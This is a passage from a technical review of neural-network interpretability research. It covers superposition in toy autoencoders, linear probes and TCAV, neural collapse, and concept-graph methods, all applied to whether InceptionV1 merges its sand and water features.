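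### Pairs of features in the 2022 experiments

To study co-occurrence in somewhat larger models, Elhage and colleagues grouped features into sets. In a correlated set, all features are active at the same time, but their strengths vary independently. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is active at a time.

With two pairs of features and a two-dimensional layer, training placed the members of a correlated pair at right angles and the members of an anticorrelated pair in opposite directions. The directions for correlated features overlapped only with those of the other pair. Similarly, with two correlated sets of ten features in ten dimensions, the directions were nearly at right angles within each set, and the overlaps were between sets. If real networks do this, sand, waves and sky would overlap little with each other and share neurons with features from another kind of scene, much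 as the car feature shares neurons with dog features.

Three correlated pairs don't fit into two dimensions in this way. When the features were sparse, training arranged the six directions in a hexagon, with the members of each pair next to each other, 60° apart. This works because, when both members of a pair are fully active and all directions have length 1, each member has a reading of 1.5 before the bias, while the other four features have readings of zero or less. The neighbour adds 0.5 to a reading that should be high anyway, and slightly smaller weights can correct the excess. If the members of a pair pointed in opposite directions, they would cancel each other out when both were active.

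As Elhage and colleagues made the features less sparse, the pairs collapsed one by one. For a collapsed pair a and b, the network stored (a + b)/√2 and discarded (a − b)/√2, as in the two-feature calculation. No pair collapsed when each feature was active in less than about 5% of inputs, and all three had collapsed by the time each feature was active in about 25%.

Stronger correlation can't explain why the pairs collapsed, because the correlation within each pair fell slightly as the pairs became active more often. The strengths within a pair are independent, so the correlation between its members is 3(1 − p)/(4 − 3p), where p is how often the pair is active. This falls from 0.74 at p = 5% to 0.69 at p = 25%. Over the same range, several pairs became more likely to be active at once, so overlapping directions caused more error. That seems to matter more here than the exact strength of the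 correlation within a pair.

As Elhage and colleagues describe the results, the toy model places correlated features at right angles if there is room, places them side by side if there isn't, and merges them into one direction if even that isn't possible. On this account, sand and water would truly merge only if neither of the other arrangements were possible. A merger would also lose information that InceptionV1 uses, since water activations in mixed4c support "sea lion" and "hippopotamus" as well as "sandbar".

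### When interference helps

Real features occur together in groups larger than pairs. Sand occurs with water, shells, umbrellas and boats, which also occur with one another. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied an autoencoder of the 2022 type on data with these richer correlations and concluded that the earlier account of superposition was incomplete.

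The researchers took their text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and kept the 10,000 most frequent words after removing common ones such as prepositions. Each example represents a block of 20 lines or paragraphs as 10,000 zeros and ones, with a 1 for every word that appears in the block. They trained the network on about 1.6 million such examples. The setting is called Bag-of-Words Superposition, or BOWS, because it ignores word order. Since every feature is a known word, the researchers can check exactly what the network has stored.

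The network's reconstruction of word i is

f′ᵢ = ReLU(‖dᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (dᵢ·dⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

where fᵢ is 1 if the word is present and dᵢ is its direction in the narrow layer. The first term is the signal, the word's contribution to its own reading. The sum is the interference from all the other words that are present. In the 2022 account, interference is mainly noise. Training keeps it small or negative, and a negative bias followed by the ReLU removes what is left.

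Prieto and colleagues show that interference can also be constructive, which means that it supplies part of the correct answer. A small example makes this clearer. Add a third feature, shore, whose strength is always the average of the other two, k = (s + w)/2, and store all three in two dimensions. The directions have to overlap, but the features carry only two independent quantities, so the best linear code recovers all of them exactly. Two of its readings are

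sand: (5/6)s − (1/6)w + (1/3)k = s

shore: (1/3)k + (1/3)s + (1/3)w = k

Only a third of the shore reading comes from the shore feature itself, and the rest is interference from sand and water. The sand and shore directions are only about 51° apart, yet neither feature is lost.

This kind of exact recovery requires low-rank data, in which a few underlying quantities determine all the features. Text is only approximately low-rank, so some harmful interference remains, and the network still uses its ReLU and negative biases to suppress it.

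This amends the 2022 account by showing that correlated features can lie close together and still be recoverable. The pairs in the earlier experiments collapsed because the difference between two partners varied on its own, so no other feature could help to reconstruct it. The amendment is partly one of emphasis, since the hexagon already placed correlated features side by side, and Elhage and colleagues had noted that their models favoured positive interference between them. Prieto and colleagues explain when such interference is useful and show that it occurs with real word statistics.

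The shore example works because shore is a weighted sum of sand and water. But a feature that is active only when both are present isn't a weighted sum of the two, so a linear readout couldn't recover it exactly from the same two dimensions.

### The circle of months

The names of the months are an example of constructive interference on real data. In the Wikipedia text, January occurs more often with December and February than with August, and the other months follow the same cyclical pattern. PCA on the month columns of the data arranges the months in a circle. Prieto and colleagues found the same circle in the directions that a ReLU autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions learned for the months.

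None of these directions was at right angles to another, but a linear readout recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect recovery. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition. A feature is in non-linear superposition if a non-linear readout can recover it to the chosen accuracy but no linear readout can, as with rare features in the s − w code. The setting was designed to study linear superposition, but in a model with 800 dimensions and a threshold of 0.5, only the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition, while 4,073 others were in non-linear superposition. More than half of the vocabulary was in neither group, presumably mostly because the network reconstructed those words too poorly.

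"Christmas" lies close to the months it occurs with. When it is the only word in the input, its reading is about 0.2 instead of 1. Words such as "December" and "day" supply much of the rest, and in 81% of the validation examples that contain "Christmas", the other words improve its reading. If all twelve months are present, their contributions nearly cancel because they point all around the circle.

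Words connected with the Beatles depend on context even more. "Beatles" and the band members' surnames had an R² above 0.5 in normal text, but close to zero when each was the only word in the input. The negative bias prevents related words from producing a false "Beatles", but it also causes the model to miss the word in an unusual context.

If an image classifier stored sand this way, its sand reading would be accurate on a shoreline and too low in a desert. An experimenter who tested only beach photographs could conclude that sand has its own feature, when half of the signal comes from water. A desert photograph would reveal this mistake, as well as help distinguish a sum from a conjunction.

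The positions of two words that occur together may also depend on other words. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove that the months form a circle if the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the time between them. They tested this on word embeddings, which represent each word by a list of numbers learned from co-occurrence. The circle remained even after they deleted the data on how often months occur together, because other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", still carried the information. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the theory to other symmetries and use it to explain a spherical arrangement of celestial objects in language models.

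The circle's robustness is a reason not to apply the two-feature calculation too literally. The threshold of one third assumes that sand and water are the only features in the layer. In a real network, features for shells and boats could keep sand and water close together even if the training set contained no beaches.

Some neat arrangements of features do not come from co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to say in which direction one American city lies from another, using data in which no cities were correlated. Its representations of the cities still formed a map, because the task required the network to learn coordinates. The full network was 98% accurate. Its accuracy was 93% with only the directions that encode these coordinates, and 22% without them. Prieto and colleagues call such features value-coding because they represent a quantity rather than the presence of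 something. The path from water through beach to rocky cliffs in the mixed4c atlas could conceivably reflect a quantity too, such as how much of the view is water, but nobody has tested that.

### Width and weight decay

The same data can produce merged, overlapping or separate features, depending on the width of the narrow layer. Prieto and colleagues showed this with 12 artificial features whose correlations are cyclical, like those of the months.

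| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Arrangement learned by the ReLU autoencoder |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | Circle, as in PCA |
| 6 to 10 | Opposite pairs, with the ReLU filtering out interference |
| 12 | All features at right angles |

In real text, these changes happen at different widths for different groups of words. The directions representing the months moved towards right angles with each other, while those for the Roman numerals I to X, which are rarer, still formed an ordered pattern. One layer could therefore keep the features for common materials such as sand and water apart while compressing rarer features more tightly.

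Prieto and colleagues also mapped the directions of the words with UMAP, the algorithm used for activation atlases. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings, such as sports terms or proper names, formed distinct clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but became distinct again when the researchers added weight decay.

Weight decay favours a linear code over storing features separately, particularly when there are far more features than dimensions, because the linear code needs smaller weights. To store features separately and filter out the interference, the network needs a direction of roughly unit length for each feature, so the squared weights add up to about the number of features stored. A linear code that projects the data onto m principal directions has squared weights that add up to only m.

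Words that the network reconstructed badly, with an R² below 0.3, still appeared in the right clusters on the maps. At 200 dimensions, medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology had separate subclusters, although the network could only partly reconstruct many of their words. A feature's position can show what it occurs with even when the layer has lost most of the information about the feature. An atlas of mixed5b could therefore place sand and water next to each other whether or not the layer still distinguishes them.

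### Mixed neurons without superposition

In these models the features are directions, and we can measure how much they overlap without looking at individual neurons. Researchers studying InceptionV1 usually start from neurons. A neuron can respond to two things even when its layer has no more features than neurons, as in the earlier example with sand at (2, 1) and water at (1, 2).

Shi and colleagues give an example in which two features share neurons even though their directions are at right angles. The example starts with one neuron for each feature and rotates both directions by 45°, so that both neurons respond to both features. After a ReLU, this works only if the baseline activity is above zero, because two patterns of non-negative activity can be at right angles only if no neuron is active in both.

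A neuron can also mix two inputs as a step in a calculation. One way to multiply x by y is to use the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

If a toy network has neurons that respond to x + y, those neurons respond to either input alone. Someone who tested them one input at a time might call them polysemantic, even though the network has enough neurons to represent its two inputs separately. A neuron that adds the outputs of a sand detector and a water detector could similarly be an intermediate step towards several later features, without representing "beach" itself.

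Definitions of superposition differ. Elhage and colleagues reserve the word for layers with more features than dimensions. Prieto and colleagues require only that the features' directions overlap and that some decoder can recover the features. On their definition, sand at (2, 1) and water at (1, 2) would be in superposition even in a two-dimensional layer with no other features. Shi and colleagues adopt the same definition, so they also measure the number of recoverable features per dimension, which exceeds 1 only when the layer holds more recoverable features than it has dimensions.

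### Composition and superposition

A layer can also represent a beach by activating two features at once, which is called composition. In the informal note *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) distinguishes composition from superposition because researchers often call both "distributed representation".

In the note, Olah borrows an example of coloured shapes from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. A local code has one neuron for every combination, such as "green square". A compositional code has separate neurons for colours and shapes, and activates one of each. A dense code gives each coloured shape an arbitrary pattern over as few neurons as possible, so four on–off neurons can represent 16 objects. Olah treats the dense code as an extreme form of superposition.

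The local and compositional codes look like this for sand and water:

| Scene | Compositional code (sand, water) | Local code (sand only, water only, beach) |
|---|---|---|
| Dune | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Open sea | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Beach | 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

Fusion in the strongest sense would be a change from the compositional code to the local one somewhere between mixed4c and mixed5b. With the local code, a single later neuron can respond to dunes and open sea but not to beaches, by giving positive weights to the dune and open-sea neurons and zero weight to the beach neuron. No single ReLU neuron can do this with the compositional code, because it would have to compute an exclusive OR of sand and water.

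The difference is easy to miss in an experiment, because adding the "sand only" neuron to the "beach" neuron still detects sand perfectly in the local code. Olah likewise points out that a linear probe would find "red" in a code that has neurons only for red circles, red squares and so on, although it seems wrong to say that the code has a feature for red.

Composition and superposition also compete for the same neuron states. If n features can occur in any combination, they produce 2ⁿ possible inputs, but m on–off neurons have only 2ᵐ states, so the layer can store at most m such features. If only one item is present at a time, the same neurons can store up to 2ᵐ items, though reading them out requires a non-linear step. Real features usually lie between these extremes because most combinations are rare, and the unused ones leave room for other features.

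### Storing features and computing them

These models store features that the researchers already put into the input. Each number in the narrow layer is a weighted sum, so a collapsed pair can only be a sum of sand and water, never a conjunction or a union. The models can explain why a layer might keep a sum, activate two features together or share neurons between unrelated features, but not how a network would come to compute a new feature for beaches.

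In a separate experiment on computation, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute value of each input feature. The network learned to do this for sparse features in superposition, using the identity |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). However, the absolute value function acts on one feature at a time, whereas a beach detector has to combine two.

Computing features generally takes more room than storing them. According to a theoretical result that Shi and colleagues review, about log n dimensions can represent n Boolean (true-or-false) features. But for certain families of Boolean functions, a network of fixed depth and width m can compute at most about m²/log m functions. A layer could therefore store far more combinations of materials than the network could compute.

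The 2026 results come from text, so applying them to InceptionV1, which processes images, is an inference. Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters and circles in a second collection of web text and in a two-layer transformer, so these patterns are less likely to depend on one dataset or architecture. But both experiments also used words, and the task in both was to recover which words were present.

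That task may matter more than the kind of data. An autoencoder is penalized for every difference it loses, whereas a classifier is penalized only if losing the difference changes its class scores. InceptionV1 could merge sand with water in mixed5b even with plenty of spare neurons, if no class depended on telling them apart at that stage. It could also keep them apart when an autoencoder of the same width would merge them, if the distinction helped with a few important classes. The toy models predict what happens when training favors preserving the input, but InceptionV1's training favors discarding most of it by mixed5b.

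## Whether early concepts can still be read from late layers

Sand and water may still be distinguishable in InceptionV1's mixed5b activations, even if the network doesn't need to separate them there. Researchers test whether such information has been lost with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a layer's activations while the network stays unchanged. According to *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to track how easily a linear classifier can separate the classes in each layer of a convolutional network.

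### Training and testing a probe

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) used probes to test for any concept that someone can illustrate with pictures. Probing for sand in mixed4c would take four steps.

1. Collect photographs of sand, and random photographs for comparison. (For some concepts, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures.)
2. Run both sets through the network and write down all the activations of the layer as one long list per picture.
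3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold.
4. Measure its accuracy on pictures that it hasn't seen. Kim and colleagues held out a test set one third the size of the training set.

The weights define a direction in the layer, which Kim and colleagues call a concept activation vector, or CAV.

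The fourth step is essential because the lists are so long. In mixed4c, each one has 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 numbers. With that many dimensions and a few dozen pictures, a linear classifier can almost always separate the training pictures perfectly, even if their labels are random.

A probe trained to distinguish sand from random photographs may rely partly on water, because photographs of sand often contain it. Similarly, when Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits that CEOs wear. For related concepts, they propose a relative CAV, made by training the classifier to distinguish the two concepts directly. For sand and water, one training set could contain dunes and the other open sea, with no beaches in either.

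If mixed5b had only a merged unit, that unit would give the same value for a dune and for the open sea, whether it computes a sum, a union or a conjunction. A probe used to distinguish the two would be right half the time, by chance. If separate sand and water features survive, the probe could be right every time. Perfect accuracy wouldn't rule out a beach neuron, since a layer can gain a composite feature while keeping the two it came from.

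### Results from layer to layer

Kim and colleagues applied their method to InceptionV1 and to a later version, Inception V3. Probes for colours were accurate throughout the network, while probes for objects became more accurate in higher layers.

Later layers contain no more information about objects than earlier ones, because each layer gets all its information from the layers before it. The rise for objects occurs because later layers rearrange that information so that a weighted sum can pick it out. When a probe fails in a late layer, a weighted sum can't recover the concept there, but the information may still be present in another form.

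Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, found a low-level concept that does become harder to read in late layers. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on a random tenth of ImageNet, reaching about 45% accuracy, and probed them for two concepts. These were "snake", assembled from ImageNet's 17 snake classes, and a high-low frequency boundary, where fine detail meets a smooth area, as when fur borders a plain background. The snake probe became steadily more accurate with depth, while the boundary probe was most accurate in the intermediate layers and got worse after the third of the network's four stages.

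Konz and colleagues suggest that the network combines these boundaries into higher-level concepts related to the classes. That would be concept fusion, but the drop in accuracy fits equally well with the network discarding the boundaries. The drop is also uncertain because the test set for this concept had only 20 pictures, so a single picture changes the accuracy by five percentage points. Konz and colleagues averaged over five networks, but tested all five on the same 20 pictures.

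The snake result is more secure because it rests on 170 test pictures, but it is also less surprising. The training labels identify which pictures contain snakes, which Konz and colleagues suggest may explain the steady rise. ImageNet has no class for sand or water, so in this respect they are more like the boundaries. Keeping some low-level properties to the end can still help a classifier, though. Kim and colleagues found that the colour red was important for recognising fire engines, and water could be useful in the same way for "sandbar" or "hippopotamus".

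Studies of newer networks find the same general order. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) matched the layers of a CLIP vision transformer to verbal descriptions and found that colours and textures peaked in layers 2 to 5, and objects and activities in layers 9 to 12. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a similar progression among about 6,600 learned features from three vision transformers. These studies describe what each layer emphasises, but a colour could drop out of a late layer's most prominent features and still be easy for a probe to find.

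*Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) measured the share of each image's nearest neighbours in a layer that had the same low-level category, such as rough or smooth texture. In the early layers, this share was more than 48% in every model. It fell significantly in the later layers of a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt, both trained on class labels, but stayed high until late in DINOv2 and iGPT, which were trained without them. This suggests that the decline comes from training on labels rather than from depth itself, although the four models also differ in other ways.

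### Concepts spread over several neurons

A probe can also show how many neurons it takes to represent a concept. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) compared the best single neuron for each concept with a weighted combination of all the neurons in the layer. They mainly studied AlexNet, using BRODEN, a collection of more than 60,000 images with labels for 1,197 concepts. The segmentation task was to mark the pixels that show the concept, and the classification task was only to decide whether the concept appeared anywhere in the image.

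The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single neuron.

| AlexNet layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

Fong and Vedaldi found that the exceptions were mostly concepts with very few training examples, or very small objects that are hard to locate on a coarse grid. Of the 133 exceptions for classification in conv5, 103 had at most 20 positive examples. The falling segmentation figures are therefore not a sign that single neurons take over in late layers.

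The number of neurons needed depended on the concept and the task. For segmentation in conv5, performance peaked with 8 neurons for materials and for parts of objects, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. For classification, performance on most kinds of concept levelled off by about 50 neurons. If sand and water are typical materials, each probably involves several neurons in a late layer. A single neuron that responds to both would then be weak evidence of whether the layer as a whole can separate them. Fong and Vedaldi also found neurons that served several concepts, such as one in conv5 that seemed to respond to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

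Each set of weights is a direction, so Fong and Vedaldi could add and subtract concepts. In conv5, "grass" minus "green" came closest to "earth", "path", "brown" and "sand". When they added "blue" to this, the closest concept was "sky", and "water" was also in the top five. The directions for sand and water can't be identical in that layer, because identical directions would appear in the same lists. This is weak evidence that AlexNet keeps the two concepts separate, because the similarities were small (between 0.09 and 0.22, where 1 is a perfect match) and three fully connected layers follow conv5.

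Fong and Vedaldi also tested mixed5b of InceptionV1 (which they call inception5b). It did worse than the last convolutional layer of VGG16, which they attribute to its coarser grid (7×7 positions instead of 14×14). Mixed4e, which has a 14×14 grid, did better than the VGG16 layer. So if a probe marked the waterline less accurately in mixed5b than in mixed4c, the grid alone could explain it. Classifying whole pictures as dunes or open sea would avoid this problem. The choice of pictures also matters, because Konz and colleagues found that probes trained on BRODEN did not transfer well to ordinary ImageNet photographs.

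In *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)*, Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2022) searched for concepts without concept labels. Their method takes activation vectors from photographs of one class and writes each as a combination of a few of the others. Vectors that help reconstruct one another go into the same cluster. Each cluster defines a concept, which can span several directions instead of one. This suits a concept such as "colourful shirt", whose examples vary a lot.

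In the second-to-last block of a ResNet50, the concepts for the ImageNet class "police van" matched specific parts, such as the emergency lights or the tyres. In the final block, the concepts were broader, and the first concept covered the whole upper part of the van, including the bodywork and windows, as well as some of the buildings behind it.

As in the sand-and-water observation, parts with separate representations in one layer seem to share one in the next. The evidence also has similar weaknesses. Vielhaben and colleagues made the comparison by eye and for a single class. They note that part of the effect may come from enlarging the concept maps to the size of the photograph, because the final block's maps must be enlarged twice as much. They also set the number of concepts to five in advance, and in their separate test on VGG16, existing concepts split into finer ones as this number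 increased. A broad concept could therefore contain several that a finer clustering would separate.

Their results also include late layers that represent materials separately. In the last convolutional layer of VGG16, the concepts for "trimaran", a type of sailing boat, corresponded roughly to the hull, the mast and sail, the rigging, the water and the sky. The clustering separated water from sky even though they appear together in photographs of boats at least as reliably as sand and water do in photographs of beaches.

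### Neural collapse

Training on class labels gives a network a reason to lose differences that the labels ignore. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured an extreme form of this, which they named neural collapse. It appears when training continues long after the network classifies practically all its training images correctly. They describe four changes in the last layer before the class scores:

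- The activations of all training images in a class approach the average for that class.
- The class averages become equally long and equally far apart, once the overall average has been subtracted.
- The weights for each class score line up with that class's average.
- The classifier ends up choosing the class whose average is nearest.

The first change concerns the variation within classes relative to the variation between them:

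Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C → 0

Here C is the number of classes, Σ_W measures how activations vary around their class averages, Σ_B measures how the class averages vary around the overall average, and † marks a pseudoinverse, the closest equivalent to dividing by Σ_B. In the second change, the cosine similarity between any two class averages approaches −1/(C − 1), the widest separation all pairs can have at once.

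Papyan and colleagues found this pattern in VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on seven datasets, training 480 models in all. For ImageNet they used 600 images per class and trained for 300 epochs.

Under collapse, the ImageNet classes "sandbar", "seashore" and "lakeside" would be no closer to each other than to "fireboat", although photographs of sandbars and seashores look alike. With 1,000 classes, the cosine similarity between any two classes would be about −0.001. A sandbar photograph that is mostly sand would give the same activations as one that is mostly water. The merged activation would behave like a union of everything a sandbar photograph can look like, rather than a conjunction of sand and water.

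A probe for sand could appear to work even after complete collapse, when the layer reveals only the class. Suppose that sand is visible in 90% of sandbar photographs, 60% of seashore photographs and 20% of lakeside photographs, with equal numbers of each. The best probe says "sand" for the first two classes and "no sand" for the third, and it is right for (90 + 60 + 80)/3 ≈ 77% of the photographs. Always answering "sand" would be right for 57%. The probe does better only because it has learned which classes tend to contain sand. Testing it within a single class would show this, because there it would do no better than a constant guess.

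In InceptionV1, the layer considered here is the average of mixed5b over its 49 positions, whereas an activation atlas shows single positions. If the sand and water neurons stay separate, a photograph with sand at 70% of its positions and water at the rest has average sand and water activations of (0.7, 0.3), while one with the opposite proportions has (0.3, 0.7). Collapse would have to remove this difference. This could happen if every position in a sandbar photograph gave the same mixed vector, which would look like the fused icon. It could also happen if the network adjusted the strength of its neurons so that the averages matched while single positions still differed.

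There is reason to doubt that InceptionV1 reached this state. Papyan and colleagues didn't test an Inception network, and they trained without dropout or data augmentation, both of which make it harder to fit the training images perfectly. But *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that the characteristics of collapse start to appear before a network has fitted all its training images, so InceptionV1 could still have lost some of the variation within each class.

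Collapse may also be weaker on new photographs. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that collapse did not occur on test images for a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. The atlas used photographs from the training set, so the same layer might separate sand and water more clearly in new photographs.

### Collapse before the last layer, and what survives it

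Collapse could explain a change that built up gradually between mixed4c and mixed5b only if it began before the last layer. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, Onal and colleagues, 2023) looked for it in the earlier layers of a fully connected network, a VGG11 and a ResNet18, on five small image datasets. Variation within classes fell mostly in the shallower layers and then levelled off, while the angles between class averages kept widening up to the last layer. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) similarly found that, in small networks deeper than a certain number of layers, assigning each image to the nearest class average was almost perfectly accurate in all the top layers.

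In the experiments by Parker and colleagues, training significantly reduced the variation within classes on every dataset except CIFAR-100. With 100 classes, CIFAR-100 was the most complex of the five datasets and so the closest to ImageNet. Their results are therefore a reason to expect some pressure from the labels in the middle of InceptionV1, but a poor guide to how strong it is.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested whether collapse erases the differences within a class. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five, pairing aeroplanes with dogs and cats with ships, for example, and trained a ResNet-18 on only the five merged labels. The last layer collapsed into five clusters, as expected. But each cluster still contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes, even after 1,000 epochs of training.

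To measure how much had survived, Yang and colleagues split each cluster in two with an automatic method that used no original labels. They then trained a linear probe on the resulting ten groups. It classified more than 93% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels from the start. (To match the groups with the original classes, they tried every possible pairing and kept the best.)

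A probe can sometimes recover early concepts from a late layer because it can amplify small differences. Suppose that every sandbar photograph produces the average sandbar activation plus 0.01 times (s − w) along some other direction, where s and w are the strengths of sand and water. The icon for this activation in an atlas would look the same whatever the proportions of sand and water, so the two could appear fused. A probe could still recover the difference by multiplying the small part by 100, provided that the random variation along that direction is even smaller.

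Whether merged concepts can still be separated in late layers depends on how different they are. When Yang and colleagues trained on the 20 official groups of CIFAR-100, which contain similar classes, the last layer mixed bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, but still separated the two-wheelers from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Sand and water look less alike than crabs and lobsters, which makes them more likely to stay separate. But sandbar photographs contain sand and water in every proportion, whereas aeroplanes and dogs form two distinct groups. The result also depended on the architecture, since ResNet and DenseNet kept the finer structure on the merged CIFAR-10 classes and VGG did not.

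### Readable but unused

A successful probe shows that a layer contains information about a concept, but the network may not use that information. A photograph's colours, for example, might remain readable in late layers just because nothing has removed them. The probe might also compute part of the concept itself, by combining thousands of activations in a way that no later neuron does. Konz and colleagues addressed this second problem with sparse probes, which can use only a fixed number of activations. These still detected both concepts, but far less well than the full probes.

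To find out whether a direction affects the output, Kim and colleagues measured how quickly a class score changes when the activations move a little way along the CAV:

sensitivity = ∇h · v

Here v is the CAV, scaled to length 1, and ∇h is the gradient of the logit with respect to the layer's activations. Their TCAV score is the share of photographs of a class for which this sensitivity is positive. Even random pictures produce a CAV, so they usually trained about 500 CAVs for each concept, each against a different set of random pictures. They accepted the concept only if the scores differed significantly from 0.5. This test rejected a misleading result in mixed4a, where dots had seemed important for recognising zebras.

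In a controlled experiment, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the images. The captions were more reliable for some networks than for others. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to measure how much each one relied on the object itself. The TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely matched these results. This is good evidence that the scores can reflect what a network uses, though sand and water are harder to separate than a cucumber and a printed word.

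The sensitivity could also help distinguish a sum from a conjunction in mixed4c. If later layers compute s + w, the sensitivity to sand is 1 with or without water. If they compute ReLU(s + w − 1), a photograph with sand at strength 0.8 has a sensitivity to sand of 0 without water and 1 with water at full strength. Researchers would need to compare photographs with and without water, because the TCAV score for "sandbar" would combine both kinds of photograph.

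The same comparison is uninformative in mixed5b because each logit is a weighted sum of that layer's activations. The sensitivity to a given CAV is therefore the same for every photograph, so the TCAV score for that CAV can only be 0 or 1.

A more direct control is to subtract the part of each activation that lies along the sand direction, run the rest of the network and check whether the "sandbar" score falls. If the subtraction is done in mixed4c, a larger fall when water is present would suggest that later layers combine the two. The result would still depend on the CAV, because subtracting a sand direction learned from beach photographs could also remove some of the information about water.

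## Tracing combinations across whole networks

An activation atlas has no links between its layers, and people can read weights by hand for only a few neurons at a time. Several research groups have since automated parts of this work with programs that turn a network into a graph, with concepts as nodes and a number on each link. A graph for "sandbar" could show whether sand and water in mixed4c lead to the same concept in mixed5b. What the numbers measure determines how much the graph could show about how sand and water combine.

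### Wheels and asphalt in the Visual Concept Connectome

In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) discover concepts without using labels for them. They use three steps to build one graph per class from 50 photographs.

1. Divide each photograph into regions. In the deepest chosen layer, a clustering algorithm groups positions with similar activation vectors. It then subdivides each region using the activations of the next layer down, and continues to the earliest layer.
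2. Group the regions into concepts. The program blacks out everything outside a region, runs the result through the network and averages the activations over all positions. In each layer, a second round of clustering groups similar averages, and every group that is large enough counts as a concept.
3. Measure how much each earlier concept contributes to each later one.

The third step adapts the concept activation vectors of Kim and colleagues, which measured the effect of a concept on a class score. Let v be the direction of the earlier concept, and let d be the distance between a region's activations in the later layer and the centre of the later concept. Then

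sensitivity = −∇d · v

where ∇d is the gradient of that distance with respect to the earlier layer's activations. The sensitivity is positive if adding a little of the earlier concept moves the region closer to the later one. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, but the explanation beside it requires one.) The weight of a link is the share of the later concept's regions for which the sensitivity is positive. A weight of 0.9 therefore means that the push helps in 90% of regions, even if it helps only slightly in each.

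In the graph for "tow truck" in VGG16, a concept for wheels and another for asphalt in the eighth layer both feed a ninth-layer concept that Kowal and colleagues call "wheel on the road". In the graph for "church", concepts for a church roof and the sky feed "church roof with sky in the background". Both closely resemble the apparent merger of sand and water.

However, the method makes such results likely because it obtains the earlier regions by cutting up the later ones. It also averages the activations over each region, so "wheel on the road" could be two separate features active side by side, as with the averaged icons of an atlas.

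Kowal and colleagues validated each step separately. In ResNet50, the average region grew from 4% of the image in the first stage to 48% in the last, in line with the receptive field, while regions from an older method that divides images by colour stayed at about 2%. They acknowledge that this result follows from the design of their method. They also suppressed one random concept in each of four layers, for 50 classes, and accuracy fell faster than when they suppressed random directions. Concepts with stronger paths to the class tended to produce higher class scores when the input contained only their regions. None of these tests isolates a link between two intermediate concepts, for example by removing the asphalt concept and measuring the effect on "wheel on the road".

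One graph, for the class "jay" in InceptionV1, includes the two layers from the sand-and-water comparison, mixed4c and mixed5b. Mixed5b has one concept for blue jays and another for other jays, and both receive links from bird parts, tree branches and background in mixed4c. The background concepts in mixed5b receive links only from background concepts such as branches and green leaves. This is some evidence that mixed5b combines concepts that are separate in mixed4c. But jays can also appear without branches, such as in flight, so the link from "tree branch" to "bird" probably reflects supporting evidence rather than a requirement.

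Across architectures, the graphs narrow towards the output. In ResNet50, the average number of concepts per class fell from 10.4 in the first stage to 3.0 in the last. Graphs that included every layer had about 20 concepts at their widest, 30–40% of the way through the network, and about two at the end, usually the foreground and the background. A "sandbar" graph with only two final concepts would have to combine sand and water or treat one of them as background. The method may cause part of this narrowing, though, because it divides each photograph into more and smaller regions as it moves towards the input.

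In the convolutional networks, the number of connections per concept fell with depth, while in the transformers it stayed roughly constant until the last layer. The transformers' final links to the class also varied more in weight, which Kowal and colleagues interpret as a sign that the transformers better distinguish important concepts from unimportant ones.

The second difference may be partly a ceiling effect. The final links in ResNet50 had an average weight of 0.92, and no weight can exceed 1, so there was little room for variation. Training also affects the average, which was only 0.63 in a ResNet50 trained with CLIP, a method that matches images with text.

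### Fur, claws and seals in ConceptFlow

In *ConceptFlow*, Mu, Dou and colleagues (2025) start from a list of named concepts. For one experiment, they chose ten animal classes and 49 concepts on four levels: appearance, body parts, physical traits and habits, and animal identity. They trained a five-layer convolutional network to tell carnivores from herbivores, and it reached 83.9% accuracy. The network includes an attention module that scores how relevant each concept is to a picture.

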